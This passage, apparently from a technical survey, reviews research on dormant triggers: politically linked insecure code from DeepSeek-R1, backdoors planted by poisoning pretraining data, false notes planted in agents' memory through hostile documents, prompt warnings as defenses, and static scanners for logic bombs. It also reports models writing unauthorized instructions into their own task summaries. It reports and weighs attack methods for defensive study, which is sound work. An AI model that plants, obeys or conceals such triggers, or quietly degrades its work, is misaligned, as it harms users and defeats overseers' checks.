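Training can also produce conditional behavior that nobody intended. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes a possible case. CrowdStrike gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It varied only a phrase in the system message about who the code was for, and another language model scored the results. Vulnerable code appeared in 19% of responses with no such phrase, and in 27.2% when the phrase said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also reports significantly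 less secure code after mentions of the Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

The model refused 45% of the requests to write programs for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the program in detail in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights with no outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights.

The evidence on code quality is weaker. CrowdStrike tried each of its 121 phrasings 250 times, so the 27.2% rate for Tibet is 68 vulnerable responses, against about 48 at the baseline. If the responses are independent, two equivalent phrasings would differ by that much by chance about 3% of the time, so a few such gaps among 121 phrasings would be unsurprising. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected cherry-picking because the report highlighted one very specific scenario. The wider pattern across politically sensitive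 topics is stronger evidence than the Tibet figure.

An earlier round of CrowdStrike's tests produced a larger gap. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, about 23% of standard responses were insecure or faulty, compared with more than 42% for projects linked to Islamic State.

Others have had mixed results. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz and a collaborator tried several approaches and could not reproduce the effect. In one of their experiments, though, 85% of the code was rated vulnerable even without a trigger phrase, which left little room for an increase. They warned that they had no security background and that CrowdStrike had left out many details.

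Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* tested newer models in 2026 and found that three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government. The increases were 130%, 20% and 5%. The one American model tested showed no increase. Because of refusals, only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs could be scored. Booz Allen is also a consultancy that sells security work to the US government.

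If the effect is real, its cause is disputed. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has unintended effects on unrelated behavior. On this view, training the model to follow Chinese political rules taught it to associate certain groups with something bad, and its code for them got worse. The Decoder says the cause could also be rules that call for deliberately weaker answers, or a shortage of good programming material from places like Tibet.

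The Islamic State result fits a general negative association fairly well, since hostility to that group is common outside China too, but it doesn't rule out deliberate training. Comparing the model with a version from before its political training would be a better test.

Whatever the cause, this effect poorly matches the sharp switch in the conditional-policy equation. A tester could not detect a rise from 19% to 27% in any single response, and would need to guess the topic and then collect hundreds of samples. Confirming the effect would still not show whether anyone had planted it.

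### The public record

Matsuoka reviewed sources up to 5 August 2026 and found no publicly documented forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in a released checkpoint (a published set of model weights). Matsuoka limits this finding to those sources and does not claim that no such backdoor exists. The backdoored vision models that Faisal described in November 2026 don't change this finding, because researchers made them themselves.

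The known malicious model files found in public contain ordinary harmful code rather than triggers learned in the weights. Matsuoka cites the software company JFrog, which reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Loading one of them gave an outsider control of the user's machine. A software scanner can look for this kind of code without examining what the weights have learned.

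The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that released models are clean, because confirming one would take both a reproducible trigger and evidence that somebody put it there. Such evidence is hard to get even when anyone can download and test the model, as the dispute over DeepSeek shows. Without a confirmed case, researchers have had to test detectors for weight backdoors on implants made by researchers, which may be easier or harder to find than a real attacker's.

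## How does poisoned training data turn into a trigger?

Poisoned documents, like the transcripts in the greeting example, have no effect until somebody trains a model on them, and the attacker usually has no control over that training. Someone who posts text on the web doesn't know whether a crawler will collect it, whether the developer's filters will keep it, how much other text will go in with it, or what further training will follow. A programmer can test a logic bomb before planting it, but a poisoner can only test on a small model and hope that the result carries over. The developer also has a chance to inspect the documents before training.

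### How many documents are enough

Earlier research on poisoning assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make larger models harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The rest, all smaller models, trained on either half or double that ratio, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to teach the model the very simple behavior of producing gibberish when it sees the trigger.

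The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success depended on the poisoned share of the training data, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

The loss in the previous section is a sum over examples, which suggests why the count matters more. Each poisoned document moves the weights a little towards the rule. Ordinary documents would directly counteract this only if they contained the trigger followed by normal text, and a rare trigger almost never appears in them. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which may make up for any dilution. Clean text does have some effect, though, since a poisoned model's attack success rate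 slowly fell when they continued training it on clean text alone.

They found much the same in fine-tuning. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch to German after a trigger. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. In the curve they fitted to these results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly as $\ln \ln n$, where $n$ is the size of the dataset. As $n$ goes from 1,000 to 100,000, $\ln \ln n$ rises only from 1.9 to 2.4. They warn that many other curves would fit about as well.

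But the number varies with the payload and the training set-up. Lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, raised the number of examples needed for the German backdoor from 20 to 90. Pallakonda and colleagues trained agents to send out a user's credentials, and never got a reliable backdoor from fewer than 750 examples, even when those made up 49% of the data. Reliable backdoors became common only with about 1,000 or more. The figure of 250 documents thus applies to backdoors that produce gibberish, and Matsuoka cautions that it doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data.

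The timing of the poisoning affects how easy the backdoor is to find. Souly and colleagues also planted the German backdoor in a partly pretrained model with 6.9 billion parameters. At first, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set it off. Further clean pretraining quickly stopped most of these misfires but weakened the real trigger only slowly. If poison enters early in pretraining, few similar phrases may still set off the backdoor by the end, so a tester who tries them is less likely to find it.

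### From pretraining to a working agent

A released model has normally been through several rounds of post-training, which turn a predictor of web text into an assistant or agent. Souly and colleagues tested only a simplified version, fine-tuning their German-switching models on German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, longer training of the same kind reduced it to nearly zero. But the examples were direct contradictions of the payload, which a developer couldn't choose without knowing what the payload was.

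In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor from pretraining through post-training. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into an agent that writes commands for the command line. This post-training used only clean data and had three stages: example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and practice tasks with automatic scoring. The payload was a command that would let the attacker run any program on the user's machine.

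They compared two triggers. One was a rare string that ordinary text doesn't contain, so the attacker has to place it where the agent will read it, for instance on a web page. The other was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, which could easily turn up in a user's own request. The table gives success rates after all the post-training, averaged over three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

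| Parameters | Ordinary string, 32 tries | Ordinary string, one try | Rare string, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) |

The columns for 32 tries count a prompt as a success if the payload appears at least once in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues prefer this measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. The single-try rate is closer to the risk in any one request. Comparing the two rates shows that some prompts produce the payload much more often than others. If every prompt had a 50.9% chance of producing it on each try, almost none would fail all 32 tries, but about 7% did. A tester who already suspects a trigger should therefore try it in many different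 requests rather than repeat one.

Tests on clean inputs did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, they wrote ordinary commands about as well as the clean model and never produced the payload on those tasks. The poisoned text can also read as ordinary prose, which makes it hard to detect by filtering the training corpus.

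Testing the model before post-training could also be misleading. With the ordinary string, the 1.7-billion-parameter models produced the payload for 2.9% of prompts over 32 tries after pretraining. The figure rose to 55.9% after the first clean stage of post-training, and the two later stages hardly changed it. The pretrained models had probably not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and gives commands, and the backdoor began to work once clean training taught them that format. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could pass it as safe and then make the backdoor usable without adding any bad data.

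Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts of poison, in single runs. With 250 documents, the backdoor failed in all five models they tested. The gibberish backdoor worked with 250 documents, but those were about 1,680 tokens each rather than 200, so they contained about eight times as much text. Hu and colleagues' runs with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, are a fairer comparison. In those runs, the payload appeared for at most 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 tries per prompt. A command may be harder to plant than gibberish, or post-training may have erased most of what the model learned, but these runs can't distinguish between the two explanations.

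They also do not show that a fixed count is enough for this kind of payload. Three runs each used 50,000 documents with the rare string. The success rate over 32 tries was 0.6% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on 15 billion tokens, 20.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion, and 0.8% for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. If only the count mattered, the 4-billion-parameter model should have done at least as well as the 1.7-billion-parameter one. However, results varied so much between otherwise identical runs that a single run of each model is weak evidence.

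### Triggers that never appear in the data

A model can also respond to triggers that never appeared in its training documents, because it generalizes from the ones that did. If the greeting transcripts covered only 2030 to 2035, a model trained on them might well give the new greeting in 2040 too.

Hu and colleagues tested this with their file paths. After the first stage of post-training, their largest models produced the payload for 92.2% of prompts with paths from the poisoned documents and 92.0% with paths that appeared in none of them. The models had evidently learned to respond to the company's name in a path, not to particular paths. An investigator who knew which path had triggered the payload could therefore search the training data for that path and find nothing. Searching for the company's name would find the poisoned documents, along with every harmless document that mentions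 the company.

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught models a secret response to a secret prompt without including either in the training data. The poisoned text made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. The response was a harmless string of random tokens, meant to help dataset owners find out whether someone has trained a model on their data.

The owner's test checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's 20 likeliest predictions, out of a vocabulary of 49,136. A model that had never seen the poisoned data would pass for all five tokens of a response with probability

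$$\left(\frac{20}{49{,}136}\right)^5 \approx 10^{-17}.$$

The owner therefore has a test with a negligible false positive rate, but nobody can run it without knowing the secret prompt. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, every token of the response was in the top 20, and further training on a billion clean tokens didn't change this. In the smallest, with 135 million parameters, only 20% of the tokens were in the top 20. Being in the top 20 is a much weaker requirement than producing the response, so these figures aren't comparable with the attack success rates above.

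Bouaziz and colleagues also found that the amount of poison mattered more than its share of the training data. When they kept the amount fixed, one model's score stayed at 25% with twice as much training data and fell only to 20% with four times as much. Their poisoned text hid the trigger, but it was easy to filter out because it was jumbled, and a standard quality classifier rated all of it as low quality. The poison in the agent experiments looked ordinary but contained the company's name.

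### Getting into a web crawl

All these researchers put the poison directly into the training data. An outsider would first have to get it there. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely text posted as public comments on web pages is to end up in training data. They started with 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training data. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments with their own text in saved copies of the pages. They then ran the copies through the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3, an open training set.

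For the text to reach the training data, the page must have comments, the extraction step must keep them, and the page must pass the filters:

$$P(\text{included}) = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

About 0.13% of pages would therefore carry the text into the training data. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Text in automated advertisements did not reach the training data because the saved pages do not include it.

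Graf and colleagues combine this estimate with the figure of 250 documents and conclude that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting. That range is probably too low. Their comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the gibberish experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, or roughly 30 times as much text. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker would need many more pages. The estimate also counts any page with a comment system as open to comments, although the site may block automated posts.

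Some developers also use another language model to rewrite web pages before training on the text. Graf and colleagues found that such rewriting removed gibberish-style poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims written as natural text. Their figures come from one set of filters, and the crawlers and filters at large AI companies may work differently.

They also trained models on such text, but tested for a general bias rather than a trigger. The poison favored one company over a rival, such as one carmaker over another. With 0.1% poison, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favored company in 71.5% of comparisons, up from 52.5% for a clean model. After clean fine-tuning, the difference fell to 2.6 percentage points. Smaller models kept more of the bias, the reverse of the pattern for agents.

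The two trends may differ because ordinary fine-tuning weakens a general preference more easily than a rule that applies only when a trigger is present. But fine-tuning conversations probably rarely mention rival carmakers, so they would barely exercise that preference, just as they would barely exercise the triggered rule. The two teams also used different training data and measured different things. It is hard to know which trend is the better guide to larger models until someone plants both a bias and a triggered command in the same models.

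### Frontier scale

The largest models in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters in the gibberish tests and 4 billion in the command tests, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Hu and colleagues expect those larger models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because attack success rose with every increase in size and showed no sign of leveling off. However, this trend comes from only three models, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens, and leading models train on far more.

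How much poison an attacker would need at that scale depends on whether the attack takes a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the training data. In a training set of ten trillion tokens, 0.1% is ten billion tokens, or about 50 million documents of the length used in the agent experiments. Very few attackers could get that much text past a crawler and its filters. If a fixed number is enough, as it was for gibberish, the attack is much more practical, and a larger training set gives the attacker more places to put the documents.

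Developers now often add a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses a higher proportion of carefully chosen text, and nobody knows whether these backdoors would survive it. The agent experiments also used a fixed command as the payload. An agent that hid a different flaw in each program it worked on would be harder to catch, but it might be harder to create by poisoning web text. Finding out would require poisoning the pretraining of much larger models, which Hu and colleagues could not afford.

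## How does a trigger wait in an agent's memory?

An attacker can plant a false note in an agent's memory without training the model or having access to the memory itself. In the sleeper memory poisoning tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, the attacker controlled only a document that the user gave to the assistant, and took no part in the later session.

### How an assistant keeps notes

A language model retains nothing from one session to the next, so its memory is text that the harness stores and puts back into a later prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues describe this with two equations:

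$$M' = M \cup W(U, M)$$

$$y = G(U', R(U', M'))$$

- $M$ is the set of stored notes, and $M'$ is the same set after the first session.
- $U$ is what the user supplies in the first session, usually a question and a document.
- $U'$ is a request in a later session.
- $W$ is the writing step, which decides what to save.
- $R$ is the retrieval step, which decides which notes go into the new prompt.
- $G$ is the model, and $y$ is its reply or action.

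The hostile document appears only in $U$. Once the first session is over, it can affect $y$ only through what $W$ saved.

In ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model writes its own notes to memory by calling a tool during the conversation. Other systems, such as Mem0, use a separate memory manager that reads the exchange afterwards and extracts facts worth keeping. In these tests, the manager was a second language model that saw the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document, so a false note could get into memory only if the assistant repeated its substance in the reply.

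The simplest way to retrieve notes is to put all of them into every prompt, as ChatGPT does. With a larger store, the harness has to select notes, and it can use either a second model to pick the relevant ones or an embedding model. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the harness fetches the notes whose lists are closest to that of the new request.

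### Retrieval as the trigger

A false note does nothing until a later request resembles it. The harness must put the note into the prompt, and the model must treat it as relevant to the request. Both conditions have to hold, as with the Android app that checked the phone network and the number of cameras. For example, a false note that the user prefers a certain brand of vacuum cleaner has no effect while the user asks about tax returns. The trigger is the note's topic rather than a written "if" or "when", so an inspector who searches the memory for conditions will not find it. Other notes, like the greeting rule for 2030, also contain a written condition.

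Pulipaka and colleagues tested retrieval of the false note with 100 agent tasks related to it and 100 unrelated ones. When a second model chose which notes to retrieve, it retrieved the false one for 94% to 98% of related tasks, depending on the model under test, and for 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 90% to 95% for related conversations and 3% to 8% for unrelated ones.

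Retrieval by embedding was less selective for agents than for conversations. The researchers put the false note among 40 to 60 memories and retrieved the five closest to each request. In unrelated conversations, the system retrieved false preferences only 3% to 6% of the time, less often than if it had picked five notes at random. But it retrieved false work instructions for 98% or 99% of unrelated tasks. The researchers attribute this to a general similarity between requests to an agent and instructions about work. If the other memories were mostly personal facts, the false instruction would have been among the closest matches for almost any task.

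In such a system, and in one that loads every note, retrieval hardly works as a trigger, so the note stays dormant only if the model ignores it. Models usually ignored it. When every note was in the prompt, the false instruction took effect in 7% to 11% of unrelated tasks for four of the five models that went through the whole attack, and never for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a second model chose the notes, the rate for the same four was 2% to 5%.

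### Getting the note written

The writing tests used 700 pairs, each made up of a document and a false note. In 500 pairs, the note was about the user's preferences, beliefs or circumstances, and in the other 200 it was an instruction about how the agent should do some kind of work. The table gives the share of attempts that got the false note into memory.

| Model | Preferences, model writes | Preferences, manager writes | Work instructions, model writes | Work instructions, manager writes |
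|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |

A separate manager helped in every case, because the attack then had to get past two models. How much it helped varied by manager. In a smaller comparison, five manager models saved between 24% and 64% of the false notes, and the main tests used the most permissive one.

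The largest gap between models is in work instructions, of which GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%. When no work instruction was saved, Claude openly refused in 61% of cases, often telling the user that the document contained a suspicious request. GPT-5.5 openly refused in 2% and otherwise almost always answered the question without mentioning the attempt. (The refusal figures include failures of a weaker attack, run for comparison.) A user who isn't warned that the document is hostile may give it to another assistant.

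Part of the gap comes from the harness. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false notes when the researchers presented documents and memory in the style of Claude's or Gemini's harness. Claude remained comparatively resistant to work instructions even in more permissive setups, which suggests that its safety training also matters.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three public chat websites. They got the note saved 24 times each with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 22 times with Kimi K2.6. They had chosen attacks that had already worked, so the results show that the problem exists in real products but not how often an attack would succeed.

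### Acting on the note

When the prompt contained the false instruction and the task was related to it, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on it in 60% of tests and those running Gemini 3.1 Pro in 89%. The other four models fell between these two. Claude's advantage is much smaller at this stage than at the writing stage. Pulipaka and colleagues explain that a relevant false note looks like the preferences and work habits a memory is supposed to contain, so the model can follow it and still do what the user asked.

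Instructions to send private data elsewhere were among the hardest to plant in memory, but once they were planted, every model acted on them more often than on any other kind. Whatever leads a model to reject such an instruction in a document seems to work less well when the instruction is in the model's own memory.

The three stages can be multiplied to estimate how often a whole attack succeeds. For GPT-5.5 on related agent tasks, when the model writes its own notes and a second model retrieves them, the separately measured rates give:

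$$\underbrace{0.915}_{\text{written}} \times \underbrace{0.96}_{\text{retrieved}} \times \underbrace{0.79}_{\text{used}} \approx 0.694$$

The measured end-to-end rate was 65.0%. The estimate is slightly high because its three rates come from different sets of tests. The 91.5% rate covers all 200 work instructions, but the end-to-end test used only 100 of them. Of those 100, the model saved 79, the harness retrieved 78 of the saved instructions, and the agent acted on 65 of those retrieved. In related conversations, the same method gives an estimate that is too low, about 50% for GPT-5.5 against a measured 58%.

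### Notes that fire in a later session

An attack that seems to have failed may still have left instructions in the agent's memory. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,896 cases with simulated tools. On average, hidden instructions succeeded in 8.8% of cases when they had to work within the request that brought them in, and in 32.4% when they went through memory and a later request could trigger them.

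When the agent had saved the note but the next request hadn't triggered it, Li and colleagues made another request in a fresh session. With Qwen3.5-Plus, this raised the share of saved notes that had taken effect from 41.0% to 85.6%. About three-quarters of the notes that had looked harmless on the first request took effect on the second, with no further action by the attacker, so a single clean test is weak evidence that a saved note is safe. With the smaller Qwen3.5-Flash, the share rose only from 8.5% to 18.3%.

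Some of the planted notes contained false facts instead of instructions. In one simulated case, the user asked the agent to remove a discontinued product from an online shop, and the agent deleted the wrong one because the product number saved in its memory was false. Every step appeared to follow the user's request. Planted false facts succeeded in 40.7% of cases on average, more often than planted instructions.

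Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, studied two agent harnesses, OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude Code, running on models from DeepSeek and Qwen, so their results don't describe Claude itself. The rules they tried to plant would make the agent leak information when it did an ordinary office task, such as creating a calendar event. Agents saved the rule to memory in 62% to 78% of attempts, depending on the harness and model. In tests that started with the rule already in memory, a request in a new session triggered it 31% to 93% of the time.

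Testing within one session would have missed much of this leakage. With Qwen3-Max in Claude Code, the attack leaked information in 6.4% of tests in the original session and 70% in a later session.

Huang, Zhang and Jia also put up to five harmless question-answering tasks between the planting and the trigger. They report no consistent decline, and the rates did go up and down. But after five tasks, the rate was lower than at the start in all eight combinations of harness and office task, and the average had fallen from 80% to 67%. On OpenClaw, the rate for the email rule fell from 36.7% to 10.0%. Five tasks is also a short delay for a note that may sit in memory for months.

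Where the false content is stored affects how long it lasts. Li and colleagues found that the rate at which false information in the conversation history took effect fell from 62.7% to 40.7% over 20 interactions. For the same kind of information in a saved skill (a procedure the agent writes down for reuse), the rate fell only from 68.5% to 63.1%.

Dormancy also helps notes pass checks that run when the agent saves them. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared openly harmful notes with dormant ones, which matter only in a particular context, across ten models. Without a defense, the openly harmful notes changed the agent's behavior as intended in 45.4% of cases and the dormant ones in 76.7%. A check that compared each new note with what the agent already knew cut these figures to 4.8% and 27.8%. That is a reduction of almost nine-tenths for the openly harmful notes but less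 than two-thirds for the dormant ones, which contained less for the check to flag when they were saved.

To confirm the cause, Gao and colleagues removed the planted note from what the harness had retrieved and reran the request. In the dormant cases, 92% of the corrupted answers became clean. Removing the note moved the answer away from the attacker's target by 0.41 on average with the trigger present and, by subtraction, about 0.17 without it. So some "dormant" notes had a slight effect even in ordinary use.

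### Warnings in the prompt

The simplest defense is to tell the model not to save things just because a document contains an instruction to save them. Pulipaka and colleagues tried several versions. They wrote one short warning by hand and used an automated search to improve another, revising it after each failure. They also marked every document as untrusted and placed a reminder after it. The table shows how often each model still saved a false preference when it wrote its own notes.

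| Model | No defense | Hand-written warning | Optimized warning | Optimized warning, adaptive attacker | Marked documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% | 0.4% | 25.2% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% | 6.2% | 64.6% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
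| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The hand-written warning stopped every attack on Gemini but hardly any on GPT-5.5, so a developer can't assume that a warning tested on one model will protect another. The optimized warning looks like the best choice only if the attacker doesn't adapt to it. When the attacker does, Kimi saves most of the false notes again. With either warning, the models still saved what users directly asked them to remember.

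All of these defenses act before the note is saved. Huang, Zhang and Jia tested one that also acts afterward, a reminder for the agent to save rules from outside sources only if the user confirms them, and to ask before disclosing anything because of a stored rule. For calendar tasks, the reminder reduced the share of rules saved from PDFs from 83.3% to 6.7% in Claude Code and from 53.3% to zero in OpenClaw. It was much less effective for rules in plain text, of which Claude Code still saved 84.4% and OpenClaw 66.7%.

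Once the rule was in memory, the reminder made almost no difference. The later leak still happened in 96.7% of tests in both harnesses, compared with 96.7% and 97.8% without the reminder. A likely reason is that a saved rule looks like something the user has already approved, and the model can't check this if the memory doesn't record where each note came from. When adding such a reminder to an agent that has been running for months, it therefore makes sense to review its existing notes too.

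In tests by Li and colleagues, which covered planting and triggering together, general safety rules in the prompt lowered the average attack success rate across four models from 31.8% to 21.4%. A separate model that checked incoming content and blocked suspicious writes lowered it to 16.4%. For Qwen3.5-Plus, the rules alone lowered the rate only from 36.9% to 34.2%.

### Outside the laboratory

Companies have already tried to plant notes in the memory of real assistants. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some websites' "Summarize with AI" buttons carry hidden instructions. When a visitor clicks the button, an assistant opens with a prompt to summarize the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

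The payload is mild compared with data theft, and the trigger is a later question about something the company sells. A user may find the bias hard to notice, since the assistant would seem to be giving an opinion. Laboratory results suggest that such notes are fairly easy to plant. Pulipaka and colleagues found that commercial manipulation was among the easiest aims to get into memory, and that notes promoting a product or brand influenced more conversations, on average across the six models, than any other type they tested. Microsoft counted prompts and companies, however, so its figures don't measure how many assistants saved a note or how many users got biased advice.

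Other reports from the summer of 2026 describe research rather than attacks on known victims. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July, one of them through poisoned memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from the security company Forcepoint, in which an agent saves hidden text from a web page and treats it as fact in unrelated tasks weeks later.

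A false note can enter an agent's memory without an outside attacker. According to *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in September that some of its models in training had put unauthorized instructions into the summaries they used to continue long tasks, and at least one of these instructions changed what a model did later.

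## Can a trigger be found by reading the artifact without running it?

Static scanning can find a dormant trigger without anyone having to satisfy its condition. For example, a program that will check for a date in 2030 already contains that check. But this works only if the artifact expresses the rule in a form the scanner can read, and the result is useful only if few harmless things look the same.

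### Following a condition through an app

Most malware scanners look for harmful behavior. *TriggerScope*, by Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, instead looks for the condition that triggers it, on the grounds that a logic bomb needs a narrow condition whatever its payload is. Their example is a navigation app for soldiers that requests the shortest route until 22 December 2016 and a long one afterward. A navigation app is supposed to request routes over the network, so a scanner that examines only the behavior finds nothing wrong.

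TriggerScope works on the compiled app, where the date check has lost its meaning. The compiled code calls a function, stores the answer and tests whether the answer is zero, which is how it handles thousands of other checks too. The scanner recovers the meaning in several steps:

1. It works through the program with labels in place of real values, which is called symbolic execution. The clock reading becomes "now", and the stored answer becomes "now is after 22 December 2016".
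2. It works out the full condition for reaching each block of code. Let $p$ be the date condition and $q$ whatever made the app start planning a route. The long-route request then needs $p \wedge q$ (both true), and the short-route request needs $\neg p \wedge q$ ($p$ false and $q$ true).
3. It simplifies these formulas. The app displays the route in either case, so the condition for displaying it is $(p \wedge q) \vee (\neg p \wedge q)$, which reduces to $q$. Without this step, the scanner would wrongly report that the display depends on the date.
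4. It classifies each condition. A comparison between the current time and a fixed date is suspicious, and so is a check for a particular area or for fixed wording in a text message. A game that does something every few seconds passes, because it compares two clock readings with each other.
5. It checks whether the suspicious condition controls a sensitive act, such as using the network or a file. The control can be indirect, as when one condition sets a value that a later condition tests.

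A last filter removes comparisons with 0 or −1, which programmers use to check whether a date has been set at all.

Fratantonio and colleagues ran the scanner on 9,582 apps from Google's store, chosen because they used the clock, the phone's location or text messages. It finished 9,327 within an hour each, in under four minutes on average. The table shows how many apps it would have flagged using only some of its steps.

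| What the scanner flags | Harmless apps flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any condition on time, location or messages | 1,386 | 14.88% |
| Suspicious conditions only | 462 | 4.96% |
| Suspicious conditions that control a sensitive act | 117 | 1.26% |
| The same, after the last filter | 35 | 0.38% |

It also caught all 14 malicious apps in the test. A contractor had written 11 of these for DARPA, the US military research agency, to imitate state-sponsored malware, and the other three were real. Even if the 14 apps were a random sample, the true detection rate could be as low as 77% at 95% confidence. The check for missed logic bombs in the store apps was very light. The researchers inspected 20 unflagged apps for about ten minutes each and found none.

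Two of the 35 "false positives" were worth finding. One app for locking a phone remotely would unlock it for anyone who texted a particular long string, and the researchers confirmed this on a real phone. Another app would reply to a certain message with the phone's location. TriggerScope printed the condition in both cases, so the researchers knew what message to send.

### The false positive rate in a larger test

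TriggerScope isn't public. Samhi and Bartel built TSOpen from the published description, and its results were much worse. Of 508,122 apps, it finished analyzing 405,810 and flagged 99,651. Antivirus engines found no malware in 69,822 of the flagged apps, and counting those as false positives gives a rate of 17.2%. For a store with two million apps, that rate would mean about 344,000 false alarms, compared with 7,600 at TriggerScope's rate.

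Samhi and Bartel then investigated why the two rates differed so much. They assembled 11,338 harmless apps by the same criteria as the original study, and TSOpen flagged 23.3% of those it could finish analyzing, even with common libraries excluded. Using older apps, a shorter time limit or another way of mapping which functions call which made little difference.

Two changes did bring the rate down to about 0.3%. The first was to shorten the list of 12,755 sensitive functions. When the researchers deleted entries at random, they had to remove more than 11,500 to reach that rate. TSOpen missed 45.7% of a set of malicious apps with the full list, and would miss between 70% and 95% with the shortened one. The second change was to examine only code in the app's own package, which left out more than 93% of the code in some apps.

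Part of the trouble is that the list treats ordinary acts as sensitive. The most common "sensitive" act in TSOpen's alarms, at 12.8%, was putting text on the screen. Removing only the 68 most frequent functions from the list would also have reached the low rate, but spyware does use some of them, such as those that read the phone's identification number.

It is still unclear how TriggerScope reached 0.38%. Its developers read the replication and found no significant problem, so the original figure is a poor basis for planning. TSOpen was more useful on apps already under suspicion. When Samhi and Bartel manually checked 200 apps, they used its reports to find the malicious code in under two minutes on average.

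### Comparing an app with its own kind

In *Improving Logic Bomb Identification in Android Apps via Context-Aware Anomaly Detection*, Alecci, Samhi and colleagues present DIFUZER++, a scanner that takes into account what kind of app it is checking. Asking for the phone's location, for example, is odd in a calculator but not in a navigation app. The scanner traces sensitive values, such as the phone's location or model, to the conditions that use them. It then describes each condition and the code it guards as a list of features, and checks how unusual that list is for that kind of app.

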